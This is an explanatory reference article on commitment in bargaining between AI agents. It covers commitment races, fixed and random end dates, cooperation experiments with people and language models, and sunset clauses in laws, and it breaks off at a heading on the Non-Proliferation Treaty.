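# Expiring and Revisable Commitments for AI Agents

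## Why agents bind themselves, and how early commitments go wrong

In bargaining theory, a commitment is a restriction that an agent places on its own future choices, one that others can observe and that is difficult or impossible to undo. A government that signs a treaty and a buyer who leaves a deposit have both given up options. Each may gain because the people they deal with now plan around what they can no longer do. The same holds for AI agents, which are software systems that act and negotiate for a person or an organisation. Because a programmer can write a restriction directly into such an agent, it may be able to bind itself faster and more firmly than any human negotiator could, but it may also bind itself to something foolish. Expiring and revisable commitments are meant to keep most of the gain while limiting the damage. They end on a set date, allow the terms to change when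 the agent learns something, or let the agent withdraw if it accepts a penalty.

Credibility is the degree to which others expect an agent to carry out its commitment and act on that expectation. Lock-in occurs when an agent must keep a commitment it would no longer choose. In a renegotiation, the parties bound by a commitment agree to replace it with a new one. In a release, the party owed the commitment frees the other from it.

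### The advantage of tied hands

The classic example comes from *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956). A house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but saying so achieves little. Suppose he instead makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, so he would do better to walk away, and the seller can take the $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling also noted that the seller could try to undo the bet by offering the third party a small sum to release the buyer, warning that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. The bet therefore holds only as long as the third party is hard to reach or has his own reasons to refuse.

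For a software agent, several mechanisms could replace the bet. Its operator could publish fixed code for the other side to read before dealing with the agent. The agent could put the restriction into a smart contract, an agreement written as code that a shared ledger executes automatically. An outside enforcer, such as a court or the company that owns the machines, could hold a deposit. Or the agent could hand the negotiation to a successor system trained only for it, and let the other side audit the training.

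None of these is as reliable as it sounds. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* examines most of them and finds a serious drawback in each. Large trained networks are opaque, and even a rival who could read one would not know what the agent had arranged in its surroundings beforehand. An arbitrator powerful enough to vouch for everybody might use more resources than the deals it makes possible are worth. Simple automatic devices are easy to understand but too crude for a complicated contract. Leskelä adds that threats should be harder to make credible than offers of cooperation, since the target of a threat can refuse to take part in verification that requires a lot of resources. Simple devices are a troubling exception because they suit threats well, and a demand like "60% or nothing" is simple enough for them to handle.

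The standard model of such standoffs is the game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can dare (drive straight on) or swerve. The payoffs below follow the version in *Open-minded updatelessness* by Macé, Clifton and Kollin. Each row shows one driver's choice and that driver's payoffs.

| | The other swerves | The other dares |
|---|---|---|
| **Swerve** | slightly below 0 | −1 |
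| **Dare** | 0 | −10 |

If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window and the other sees it, the second driver must choose between swerving for −1 and crashing for −10. The second driver swerves, and the first gets 0. The commitment has to be both visible and irreversible. If the second driver doesn't see the wheel go, their choice doesn't change, and if the wheel can be put back, they have a reason to hold course and wait. Nearly all the commitment's value comes from its effect on the other driver, because daring without such a signal is a poor bet. If "slightly below 0" means −0.1, a driver who doesn't know what the other will do should dare only when the chance that the other dares is below about 1%.

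Two AI agents, A and B, can face the same problem as the drivers. They work for different firms that share a data centre, and they have to divide its computing capacity. If neither binds itself, they split it evenly. But each can lock in a demand for 60% before seeing whether the other has done the same. If only one does, the other takes the remaining 40%, which is better than nothing. If both do, the demands add up to 120%, and no work runs while both locks hold.

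This is a small version of the Nash demand game. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) includes that game and Chicken in a set of games for testing language models. In its version, two players each claim part of 100 tokens, and both get zero if the claims exceed 100. The outcomes for A (60, 50, 40, 0) rank in the same order as the payoffs in the table, though the crash is milder relative to the rest. Counting capacity alone, A does better on average by locking blind if it thinks the chance of B locking is below 20%. At exactly 20%, both choices give A 48% on average. Missed deadlines or retaliation would lower that threshold towards the one in the table.

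Schelling described the same trap with letters. If an offer binds its author on signing but reaches the other party days later, both may sign before either letter arrives, and then there is no sale. He also noted that, oddly, a party known to be unable to receive messages has an advantage, because nothing the other sends can deter it. *Commitment and Conflict in Bilateral Bargaining* (Ellingsen and Miettinen, 2008) analyzes what happens when binding commitments are easy to make and never fail. Three outcomes remain after the players repeatedly rule out strategies that are worse than an alternative whatever the other side does. One side takes the entire surplus in two of these outcomes, and conflict is likely in the third.

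### The commitment race

Schelling's bargainers had already met. *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, extends the worry to agents that bind themselves long before they meet, perhaps before they have thought much about anything.

Kokotajlo's argument starts from agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences and attach no weight to how their options came about. Such an agent gives in to a credible threat whenever resisting would leave it worse off, even if the other side made the threat for exactly that reason. It also makes threats whenever it expects the victim to yield and not retaliate. When two such agents meet, the one that commits first gets its way. If A locks in a demand for 60%, B accepts the remaining 40%. Both can foresee this, so each wants to commit first. An agent that waits can learn more and choose a better commitment,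 but the reward for being first leads each agent to commit earlier than would suit the two of them together. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which a pot grows as long as neither player grabs it, yet each does better by grabbing just before the other would.

An agent commits "first" if the other agent knows of its commitment, or has worked it out, before making its own choice, even if the commitment comes later in time. Suppose A chooses on Monday and B on Friday. If A has predicted from B's code that B will lock in 60% whatever happens, without ever looking at A, then A already faces B's commitment on Monday and has reason to settle for 40%. An agent can therefore gain an advantage by refusing to look at its rival, and a rival that studies it closely can end up with the smaller share as a result.

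If both agents refuse to look at each other's commitments, those commitments may clash even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, and the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, their commitments lock them into war.

Both standards are respectable, but they can give different divisions of the data centre's capacity. The Nash solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could possibly have gained. Suppose A could use all of the capacity and B at most two thirds of it, and every unit in use is worth the same to either. The Nash solution is then 50–50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is 60–40 in A's favour,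 which gives each side 60% of its maximum. If A locks in 60% on the second standard and B locks in 50% on the first, their demands total 110% of the capacity, and each has grounds to see the other as the aggressor.

### Objections to the argument

People rarely fight to the death over divisions of this kind, partly because whoever gives in to one bully invites the next. Kokotajlo accepts that reputation settles most everyday cases but doubts that it will settle all of them. The folk theorem, a standard result about repeated games, implies that patient players can sustain very lopsided divisions as well as fair ones. An AI system can take on a devastating commitment by altering its code, which no human can do on a whim. Some such systems may be hard to retaliate against, or may not expect to meet many others who would remember what they did. Leskelä also doubts that reputation is enough where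 stakes rise over time, because an agent planning for the long run would keep its word while little was at stake, even if it meant to break it later. Reputation can also bind an agent to a commitment. In Schelling's example, a union that negotiates with many employers makes any retreat dramatically visible, so that retreating would do too much damage to its reputation.

Another reply is that sensible agents would not make such commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the race pushes them to commit while they are less sensible than they will later be. But a more specific proposal is to commit to a fair demand, and to reject unfair ones with a probability that rises with how unfair they are. If B thinks 50% is fair, it can accept a demand for 60% with a probability just under five sixths. A then expects slightly less than 50% from a demand for 60%, so A has nothing to gain by demanding it.

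Anthony DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, argues that this works only if nearly every agent adopts the same policy, or if the others adjust their demands to it. B has little reason to expect A to adjust. B fixed its own policy without regard to A's so that A could not exploit it, and A may have reasoned in the same way. DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fair ones are acceptable to a wider range of agents. But he argues that agents can think a risk of conflict is worth taking beforehand, even though they all regret the conflict afterwards.

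The best evidence for optimism about early commitments comes from people. In *Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025), pairs of participants divided 12 euros. One made a proposal and the other accepted or rejected it. If they failed to agree, the proposer got 2 euros and the responder nothing. In one version, the responder could first bind herself irrevocably to a minimum. A purely self-interested responder would demand 10 euros, but responders asked for about half. When both sides could bind themselves at the same time, they clustered around the even split, and in the late rounds they lost almost no money to disagreement, while rejected offers still wasted a good deal in the ordinary game without commitments. These results count against the bleakest predictions, but they also depended on the participants' shared sense that 12 euros divides naturally into six and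 six. Two AI agents with different training, or with different uses for the capacity, may have no such common point.

The most optimistic objection is that capable systems would find a technical fix. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, makes this case for distant agents that can only simulate each other. It mainly argues that these agents don't need to hurry. Each has to commit before it looks at the other's commitment, but it can delay looking for as long as it likes and use the time to think. Both sides would then aim near the middle.

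For the errors that remain, the post proposes a graded penalty in place of all-out conflict. An agent that demands 51% destroys whatever the other takes beyond 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls short of 51%. If both do this, each ends up with 47%. In the data centre example, two agents that each demanded 60% would get 20% apiece, which is a heavy loss but better than nothing. (If both demand d%, with d between 50 and about 67, each keeps 200 − 3d percent.) Without the extra half point, an agent could demand 70% at no risk, because even against a firm opponent it would keep as much as a modest demand would have brought.

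Within four days the author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent that commits without looking does better still if it makes an exception and yields to anyone who made an unconditional demand before they could have known about the exception. This seems harmless, because the exception can't have encouraged a demand from someone who didn't know about it. But if many agents make the exception, crude unconditional demands win and the race returns. A commenter had argued that refusing such demands is still worthwhile, because it makes the earlier decision to become immovable less attractive. The author conceded that this might be the better account, but became less sure that races end fairly at all. The original claim survives in a more modest form, that a graded penalty can keep a small overlap from becoming a disaster. Safe Pareto improvements are a more general approach to the same aim.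 They are changes in how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off, whatever strategies they started with.

### Commitment without a steering wheel

An agent may not need a separate device for each commitment. It can be updateless, which means that it chooses a policy from an earlier state of knowledge and follows it even when later information makes another action look better. Macé and colleagues illustrate this with a driver, Alice, whose opponent moves first but predicts her perfectly. An ordinary Alice who sees the opponent dare will swerve, since −1 beats −10. The opponent foresees this and dares. An updateless Alice chooses the policy that would have been best before the game began, which is to dare whatever she sees. The opponent foresees that too and swerves, so she gets 0. Her policy fails only against an opponent who dares regardless. If she gives such an opponent a prior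 probability p, always daring has an expected payoff of −10p and yielding to a darer has a payoff of −1, so she should always dare when p is below one in ten. Kokotajlo likens becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, which is why he sees a race towards it. Becoming updateless does not end the race, though. DiGiovanni points out that two updateless agents that each disregard the other's demand are back in Chicken, each choosing without knowing what the other will do. Alice may also never have conceived of an opponent who dares regardless, so Macé and colleagues propose an "open-minded" version of updatelessness that lets her reconsider when she discovers such a possibility.

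Waiting to commit can prevent good agreements as well as bad ones. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* considers deals that are possible only while the outcome is unknown. The United States and China might agree on a fixed division of future resources while neither knows which would otherwise come out ahead. Once one side knows it is winning, it has much less reason to sign. Similarly, A and B might insure each other against bad luck by fixing their shares before either knows whose workload will grow, but the arrangement has value only if the lucky one cannot back out.

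Early commitments therefore need protection against several kinds of failure. A's demand for 60% may clash with a commitment that B has already made or is making at the same moment. A may have asked for 60% only because it did not know that B needs at least 45% to run its service. Or the demand may have been sensible at first but become harmful since, because A's workload has shrunk or the data centre has doubled in size. A remedy for one of these failures may not help with the others. An end date shortens a deadlock but does not prevent it, and a right to reconsider on new information is of little use to two agents that already understand their clash and cannot back down. Each remedy also makes the commitment less credible. If B knows when A will be released from its commitment, or what would release it, B can wait for that moment or try to bring it about. The design problem is to limit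 each kind of failure while leaving B enough reason to take the commitment seriously.

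## Fixed end dates: how long a commitment should last

The simplest protection against lock-in is an end date. A's demand for 60% then binds only for a fixed term and lapses on a date that B can read in A's code. Nobody has to judge whether circumstances have changed or whether an excuse is genuine. But B can wait for that date, so a term that is too short gives A no leverage.

### The shortest term with any force

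Suppose A has locked in its demand and B has not. B can concede now and take a share s of the capacity, or hold out until A's lock expires after a term T and then take a larger share s′. No work runs in the meantime. If B discounts the future at a rate r, waiting is worth s′e^(−rT) today. Conceding is at least as good when s ≥ s′e^(−rT), which means

T ≥ ln(s′/s) / r.

Here s is 0.4 and s′ is 0.5, the even split A and B would reach without a lock. With a discount rate of 0.1 a month, the shortest lock that could make B accept A's demand is ln(1.25)/0.1, or about 2.23 months. (This model and the other calculations about A and B in this section are illustrations made for this reference.) A rate of 10% a month is steep and suits a firm with urgent deadlines. At 10% a year, the same demand would need a lock of about 27 months. A one-month lock would leave A worse off than no lock, because B would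 wait for it to expire and each would get a 50% share one month late, worth about 45% of the total today.

The formula depends on two assumptions. One is that a concession lasts. If B gave up the extra capacity only until A's lock expired, it would concede to a lock of any length, since 40% in the meantime beats nothing. In practice, concessions often become precedents. *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (Pei, 2025) models negotiations in which each agreement becomes the starting point for the next. Players who look ahead may then refuse to concede even at the risk of a breakdown. But the outcome need not be bad. When commitments cost almost nothing and the players are very patient, the model has equilibria in which both nearly always commit to demanding exactly half.

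The other assumption is that A does not lock again as soon as the term ends. If B thinks there is an even chance that A will, and expects to give in if that happens, waiting brings B 45% on average instead of 50%, and the shortest effective term falls to about 1.2 months. A reputation for renewing makes short commitments more forceful but weakens the protection the end date was supposed to give.

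Suppose both agents lock in a demand for 60% at the same moment, each for 2.23 months. Nothing runs until the locks expire, and then they split the capacity evenly. The delay destroys a fraction 1 − e^(−rT) of the total value. At the shortest effective term, this equals 1 − s/s′, or 20%. The loss doesn't depend on the discount rate, because a more patient opponent loses less from each month of delay but takes more months to give in, and the two effects cancel exactly. For a demand of d against an even split, the loss is 2d − 1, so a demand for 55% risks 10% of the value and a demand for 70% risks 40%. An end date caps the loss from a clash, but any term long enough to work as a threat risks at least this much.

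The cap also makes locking more tempting. After a clash at the shortest effective term, each agent gets half of the remaining 80%, which is the same 40% it would have got by conceding. An agent that locks blind gains ten points if the other has not locked and loses nothing if it has. With permanent locks, locking blind was worthwhile only if the chance of the other doing so was below 20%. The table gives the corresponding thresholds for other terms, with all shares in today's value. The last column shows each agent's average share if both lock with the threshold probability, when neither can gain by locking more or less often.

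| Term | Each agent's share after a clash | Locking pays if the other's chance of locking is below | Average share if both lock at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23 months | 40% | 100% | 40% |
| 6 months | 27% | 44% | 46% |
| 12 months | 15% | 29% | 47% |
| No end date | 0% | 20% | 48% |

If both agents gamble deliberately, a shorter term makes each clash less damaging but makes clashes so much more common that both agents do worse on average. An end date is more useful when the agents haven't weighed the risk of a clash. Kokotajlo's two AI systems, which each resolved to punish a different kind of bully, did not consider the odds of meeting each other, so a cap on the length of their war would have limited the damage without making war more likely.

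A lock also stops putting pressure on newcomers before it expires. If B first needs capacity when A's 12-month lock has two months left, B will wait for it to expire. Only about the first 9.8 months of that term put pressure on a newcomer, so a demand that has to hold against newcomers for a full year needs a term of about 14 months.

### The best term when circumstances change

A long term has a cost even if nobody resists it, because the commitment may stop making sense. Suppose that it brings a benefit b a year while it fits the circumstances and a loss l a year once it no longer does. Changes arrive at random, at a rate of c a year, so the chance that the commitment still fits after t years is e^(−ct). At the end of each term the agent can pay a cost k to renew the commitment on terms that fit again. Leaving discounting aside, the average value per year of a term T is

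V(T) = [(b + l)(1 − e^(−cT))/c − lT − k] / T.

When a change within any one term is unlikely, this is close to b − (b + l)cT/2 − k/T. The middle part is the expected cost of outdated terms, which grows with T, and the last part is the cost of renewal, which shrinks. The best term is where a small change in T moves the two by equal and opposite amounts:

T ≈ √(2k / (c(b + l))).

Suppose A's 60% is worth 10 a year while A has the workload to use it, and costs 30 a year in fees and quarrels once the workload has shrunk. If such a change comes once a decade on average (c = 0.1) and renewal costs 2, the best term is about one year, worth about 6.1 a year. A four-year term is worth only about 2.5 a year, and a six-year term is worse than no commitment. A three-month term is worth only 1.5 a year because renewals cancel most of the benefit. Moderate mistakes matter much less, since terms of six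 months and two years are both still worth 5 or more a year. Because of the square root, changes would have to come four times as often to halve the best term.

The renewal cost k includes both paperwork and the risk of another clash, since every expiry reopens the question of who gets 60%. If software agents could settle that question easily enough to lower k from 2 to 0.05, the best term under the formula would be about 1.9 months. That is less than the 2.23 months A's demand needs to have any force, so A would have to choose between a commitment short enough to keep up with its circumstances and one long enough for B to take seriously.

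Economists worked out a similar trade-off for wage contracts. In *On Indexation and Contract Length*, Gray (1978) treated the length of a contract as something the parties choose. The cost of negotiating is a reason to make contracts longer, and uncertainty about the economy is a reason to make them shorter. Dye (1985), in *Optimal Length of Labor Contracts*, took up Gray's theory and studied contracts of both fixed and random length. In this literature both sides want an agreement and neither uses it as a threat, so there is no equivalent of the 2.23-month minimum.

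Harris and Holmstrom (1987), in *On the Duration of Agreements*, replaced the cost of negotiating with the cost of information. In their model of a borrower and a lender, costly information is enough to explain why contracts run for several periods but not indefinitely. This may fit AI agents better than a model of negotiating costs. Two programs can exchange a thousand offers in a second, but A still has to find out whether B's needs have changed, and B may have reasons to exaggerate them. The relevant k could therefore stay high even when negotiating costs are negligible.

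Wage contracts often have fixed terms, even though the parties could instead agree to end them when conditions have changed enough. *On the prevalence of labor contracts with fixed duration* (1992) explains why. A contract can link wages to consumer prices, but the same link applies to very different kinds of economic shock, so it is always somewhat wrong. The resulting loss grows as the length of the contract becomes more variable. The cost of writing contracts depends only on their expected discounted length, so making the length more variable saves nothing to offset this loss.

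*Discrete shocks and fixed duration of labor contracts* contains a stronger result for shocks that arrive one at a time. A fixed-term contract beats any contract that ends when the price index reaches an upper or lower limit, except one that ends at the first shock. Many shocks can accumulate while the index stays between its limits, and a contract that depends on those limits has no final date to stop the damage. A and B can therefore do worse with a poorly chosen trigger than with a fixed end date.

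An end date protects the other party only if the restriction ends on that date. Union contracts often remain in force after they expire while the parties negotiate new ones, so how long they last depends on the talks. If A's lock likewise continued until the two agents reached a new deal, B would gain nothing by waiting, and a clash between two such locks could last indefinitely. Legislators face a related difficulty with sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless legislators renew it.

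### Why cooperation fails before a known end

An end date damages agreements that rest on mutual restraint in a different way. Suppose A and B each promise to stay within half of the capacity for four months, and no code or court enforces the promise. In any month, each does better by taking more than its half, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both break the promise than if both keep it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Fear that B will retaliate in the second month might keep A honest in the first.

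In the fourth month there is no later month in which to retaliate, so both overrun. Both can foresee this in the third month. Holding back then will not lead the other to hold back in the fourth, so neither has a reason to do so. The same reasoning applies to the second month and then the first. Game theorists call this unravelling, and they call the method of reasoning from the last round to the first backward induction.

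The conclusion depends on the players knowing everything about each other. *Rational cooperation in the finitely repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1982), by David Kreps and three co-authors, confirms that defection in every round is then the only equilibrium, but shows that uncertainty about the other player's options, motives or behaviour can make cooperation rational. If A thinks B might be the sort of agent that cooperates until someone betrays it, A has a reason to cooperate for most of the term, and B has a reason to act like that sort of agent, even if it isn't one.

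Commitments that a machine or an outsider enforces do not unravel like this. If A has written its demand into code that it cannot change, the code is as binding on the last day as on the first. Unravelling threatens promises that the parties keep only because they expect future dealings. Even these promises can survive an end date if the parties expect to deal with each other afterwards, because breaking a promise in the last month could still harm those later dealings.

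### Random end dates

The agents can stop the unravelling by making the end unpredictable. Suppose that after each month a random draw gives the agreement a three-in-four chance of continuing. It still lasts four months on average, since the expected length is 1/(1 − δ) when δ is the chance of continuing. But no month is certain to be the last, so backward induction has no final month to start from.

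A random end date also keeps a hard lock from weakening over time. If A's lock has the same chance of ending at every moment, a newcomer faces the same expected wait whenever it arrives. If the lock ends at a rate of h a month, waiting is worth s′h/(h + r), and B should concede as long as h is no more than rs/(s′ − s). In the running case, that limit is 0.4 a month, so the lock must last at least 2.5 months on average. This is slightly longer than the 2.23-month minimum for a fixed term, but the pressure on B lasts until the lock ends.

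If both agents lock in this way and a separate random draw releases each one, the first to be released can concede to the other. This reduces the expected loss from the clash to about 11%, compared with 20% when both wait for the same fixed date, which makes locking blind even more tempting.

The drawback of a random end date is that nobody can plan around it. A lock that lasts 2.5 months on average has about a 14% chance of lasting more than five. In the model of changing circumstances, a random term that averages one year is worth about 4.4 a year, compared with 6.1 for a fixed year. Even the best random term, which averages about nine months, is worth only about 4.5. Very short terms waste the effort of renewal, and very long ones leave the agent stuck with outdated terms, much as in the models of wage contracts. A guaranteed minimum before the draws begin would restore some certainty.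 So would a notice period, but it would again create a known last stretch. B must also be able to check that A cannot influence the draws, or A could end the lock whenever it liked.

### Known and random ends in experiments

*Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) provides the cleanest comparison of known and random ends. In the experiment, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played prisoner's dilemmas for money. Some games lasted one, two or four rounds, and the players knew the length in advance. In the others, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game went on. Dal Bó chose the odds so that the random games had the same expected lengths as the fixed ones. No two players met in more than one game, and the pairing kept a player's choices from affecting how later partners behaved. The table shows the share of players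 who cooperated in each of the first four rounds. It leaves out the first three games under each set of rules, when players were still learning.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known end after four rounds** | 34.6% | 21.6% | 19.0% | 10.6% |
| **Random end, 3/4 chance of continuing** | 46.2% | 40.8% | 38.8% | 34.6% |

When players knew when the game would end, they cooperated in the last round about as rarely as in single-round games, where the cooperation rate was around 10%. They also anticipated the end, since fewer of them cooperated even at the start.

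A random end did not always help. Dal Bó used two sets of payoffs. If one defection ends all future cooperation, the chance of another round must be at least 54% to make cooperation worthwhile under the first set and at least 45% under the second. He set the chance at 50% for both, so cooperation was worthwhile only under the second. Both players cooperated in 3.2% of rounds under the first set and 18.8% under the second. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette later had people play between 23 and 77 random-length games each for *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011). Cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience if the odds and payoffs could not support it in equilibrium. An agreement with a random end therefore needs a high enough chance of continuing, which means a longer average term.

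Normann and Wallace (2004), in *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments*, found a much weaker effect. Their 80 students each played one long game with a single partner. Average cooperation over the first 22 rounds was 41.8% when players knew that the game would end there and 51.1% when they knew only that it would last at least that long. In two versions with a random ending after round 22, it was 60.0% when the chance of continuing was one in six and 61.3% when it was five in six. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only ten pairs in each version, the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The known end did significantly reduce cooperation in the last three rounds, while the other rules did not.

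The two results are easier to reconcile if unravelling is something people learn. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested this by having students play 20 or 30 games in a row, each with a known end. The games lasted four or eight rounds and had payoffs that made cooperation either easy or difficult. In the easy eight-round game, cooperation in the first round rose from 79.7% in the first 15 games to 88.2% in the later ones, while cooperation in the last round fell from 9.0% to 3.0%. Players were learning to cooperate up to some round and then defect. Among pairs that got past the first round, the most common point of breakdown moved about one round earlier for every ten games played. Normann and Wallace's students played only one game, so they could not learn this from earlier endings.

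Embrey and colleagues also tested the idea that long games help because people cannot reason back through so many rounds. They calculated the minimum probability a player must assign to the partner cooperating until betrayed, rather than always defecting, for cooperation to be worth trying. This minimum is about 19% in the easy eight-round game, 100% in the difficult four-round game, and about 41% in both the easy four-round game and the difficult eight-round game. First-round cooperation did not differ significantly between the two games with the same minimum, even though one was twice as long. A longer term seems to help mainly because it gives the parties more to gain from cooperating.

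Cooperation also unravelled slowly. When Embrey and colleagues used the students' estimated learning habits to simulate 1,000 easy eight-round games, plenty of early cooperation survived. People who know when a valuable agreement will end may therefore stop cooperating in the last few rounds but still cooperate in most of the earlier ones. Cooperation between software agents might unravel faster, since they could play thousands of practice games before their first real one.

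Language models have so far responded to end dates in very different ways. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested six models with Dal Bó's design. The models cooperated 24.0% of the time with a known end after four rounds and 37.8% with a random end of the same expected length. The wording of the instructions explains much of this gap, which resembles the human result. The models cooperated more in a game with a zero chance of continuing (33.3%) than in a game described as lasting one round (16.2%), although the two games are identical. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 cooperated every time under the first description and 37.5% of the time under the second. Most of the gap between known and random ends came from the two Claude models, and three of the other four cooperated slightly less when the end was random.

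Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, found that small open models in the Qwen 2.5 family were similarly insensitive to timing in a game where four players choose how much to pay into a shared pot. The models cooperated more when the game had no definite end, but they did not defect in the last round even when the instructions pointed out that round.

Other models do react to the end of a game, sometimes abruptly. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) describes tournaments in which the chance that a match would end after each round was 10%, 25% or 75%. Google's Gemini became less forgiving as this chance rose and defected unconditionally at 75%. OpenAI's model became more forgiving as it rose from 10% to 25%. In the ten-round games with a known end in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*,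 Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 56.9% of the time in the final round, while OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano hardly cooperated in any round. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than 54% of the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth. Newer models have since replaced all of these and may behave differently. If A has to rely on B's restraint until a known date, B's earlier good behaviour is weak evidence of how B will act at the end.

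## Sunset clauses in laws and treaties

Governments have long put end dates on their own commitments, so there is a record of what happens when those dates arrive. A legislature can repeal a permanent law whenever it likes, so a sunset clause gives it no new formal power. But the clause shifts the burden of gathering enough support from opponents who want to repeal the law to supporters who want to keep it.

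How much this matters depends on how many parties can block a decision. An American law normally needs the House, the Senate and the president. Suppose each has an 80% chance of favouring a certain rule, independently of the others. A permanent rule disappears only if all three want it gone, a 0.8% chance, while a rule with a sunset clause survives only if all three want to keep it, about a 51% chance. In practice the three would bargain, but opponents of the rule would be in a much stronger position if it had a sunset clause.

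Only A and B have vetoes. If a permanent agreement gives A 60% of the data centre's capacity and B 40%, A can keep its share by refusing every change. But if the agreement expires after a year, B can end it by refusing to renew.

People use the word "sunset" loosely, and some clauses with review dates leave the ordinary default in place.

| Default | If nobody acts | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
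| Lapse unless renewed | The rule ends | Whoever wants to keep it | A surveillance law with an end date |
| Renewal unless stopped | The rule runs for another term | Whoever wants to leave | A subscription that renews itself |
| Review without lapse | The rule continues | Whoever wants a change | A treaty with a conference every five years |

### Deciding again with better information

The main argument for sunset clauses is that lawmakers often have to act before they know much. Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) argues that temporary laws therefore suit newly recognised risks. Lawmakers can respond at once, watch what happens and decide again later.

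People who would refuse a permanent rule may also accept one with an end date. Suppose B thinks that under a proposed division it has a 60% chance of gaining 5 a year and a 40% chance of losing 10 a year. Over ten years B expects to lose 10, so it refuses. Now suppose the division ends after one year unless both sides renew it, and one year is enough to find out which case holds. B expects to lose 1 in the first year, but it will renew only if the division benefits it, so it expects to gain 27 over the other nine.

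This assumes that B learns something. Lawmakers may learn little from a law that applies to everyone at once, because they cannot see what would have happened without it. Sofia Ranchordás's *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation* (2014) considers sunset clauses alongside experimental laws, which apply for a limited time to a limited group or area. Lawmakers evaluate the results before deciding whether to extend the rule to everyone. The drawback is that people in similar situations live under different rules, and none of them can be sure which rule will last.

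In *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001), the political scientist Barbara Koremenos presents a formal model of how states learn under a treaty. The states are unsure how the agreement will divide the gains from cooperation. They learn this from experience and can then renegotiate at a cost. A limited term becomes more attractive as their uncertainty about the division grows. It becomes less attractive when results vary more for reasons unrelated to the treaty, because this noise makes it harder to see how the treaty is working.

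Under the standard formula for learning from noisy observations, T years of experience remove a share Tv/(Tv + n) of the parties' initial uncertainty, where v is the variance of that uncertainty and n is the variance of each year's noise. When n equals v, one year removes half of the uncertainty and four years remove 80%. When n is ten times v, four years remove only 29% and 25 years remove 71%. With that much noise, parties to a short-term agreement would renegotiate knowing little more than when they signed.

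This kind of learning justifies one limited term followed by a lasting commitment, because there is nothing left to learn after the first term. Repeated end dates need another justification, such as circumstances that keep changing. Koremenos studied that case in *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (2005), using a random sample of roughly 150 agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. States limited the duration of agreements more when the future was more uncertain and when the parties were more averse to risk, and less when renegotiation was costly. A similar trade-off determines the best term for A's lock. But the study examines what negotiators write into treaties, and an end date that seemed sensible when it was written may still cause problems when it arrives.

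### Renewal without scrutiny

The legal scholar Rebecca Kysar argues in *Lasting legislation* (2011) that sunset clauses harm the political process and do not tend to give lawmakers better information or more flexibility. Official cost estimates in the US Congress cover a fixed number of years, so they omit the later costs of a permanent law. Defenders of sunset clauses say that a temporary law reveals its full cost over successive renewals, but this benefit is disputed.

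The 2001 tax cuts show how a sunset clause can fail. Congress wrote them to end after 2010, which made them look cheaper by keeping the cost of any extension out of the original estimate. It then extended them for two years and later made most of them permanent.

When a provision repeatedly expires, lawmakers also get more chances to seek support from groups that depend on it, and those groups have difficulty planning. Congress created a tax credit for research in 1981, extended it many times and made it permanent only in 2015. Before then, a firm planning a laboratory that would take ten years to pay off could not count on the credit for most of that time, even though Congress nearly always renewed it eventually.

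Fagan and Faure (2011), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars*, accept Kysar's argument for tax law but think she applies it too broadly. Evidence from American states gives them some support. Quandt, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, summarises research with T. Jones in which sunset clauses for whole agencies were associated with the most consistent economic gains, though the gains varied considerably between states. Clauses for individual rules helped only where lawmakers examined the rules carefully and the rules expired unless lawmakers acted to keep them. These are correlations, and states that review their agencies carefully may be better run in other ways. Still, the findings fit the idea that an end date does little if everyone expects renewal.

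### Bargaining at the moment of renewal

Renewal can change the terms of an agreement even when everyone wants to renew. Suppose A and B's 60–40 agreement is about to end. If it lapses, A can get the equivalent of 10% of the data centre's capacity elsewhere, and B can get 20%. Together they therefore gain 70 percentage points by renewing. Under the Nash solution, each gets its fallback plus half of that gain, which gives A 45% and B 55%. Although neither agent's workload has changed, A loses 15 points because it would lose more from a lapse.

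A can prepare for this by arranging spare capacity. If that raises its fallback from 10% to 40%, the extra falls to 40 points and the Nash solution gives A 60% again. But A may be paying for machines it never expects to use. Frequent end dates can therefore waste resources even when every renewal succeeds, because each side has a reason to look as if it could manage without the other.

The same mechanism can help a legislature control the executive. Mercatus Center's *Sunset Legislation in the States* describes the regular review of state agencies as a bargaining tool that makes the legislature's veto credible. Lawmakers may have to pass a bill over the governor's objection to abolish a permanent agency, but an agency with an end date closes if they do nothing. This gives the agency a reason to listen to them well before that date.

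### The Non-Proliferation Treaty: one long term, then permanence

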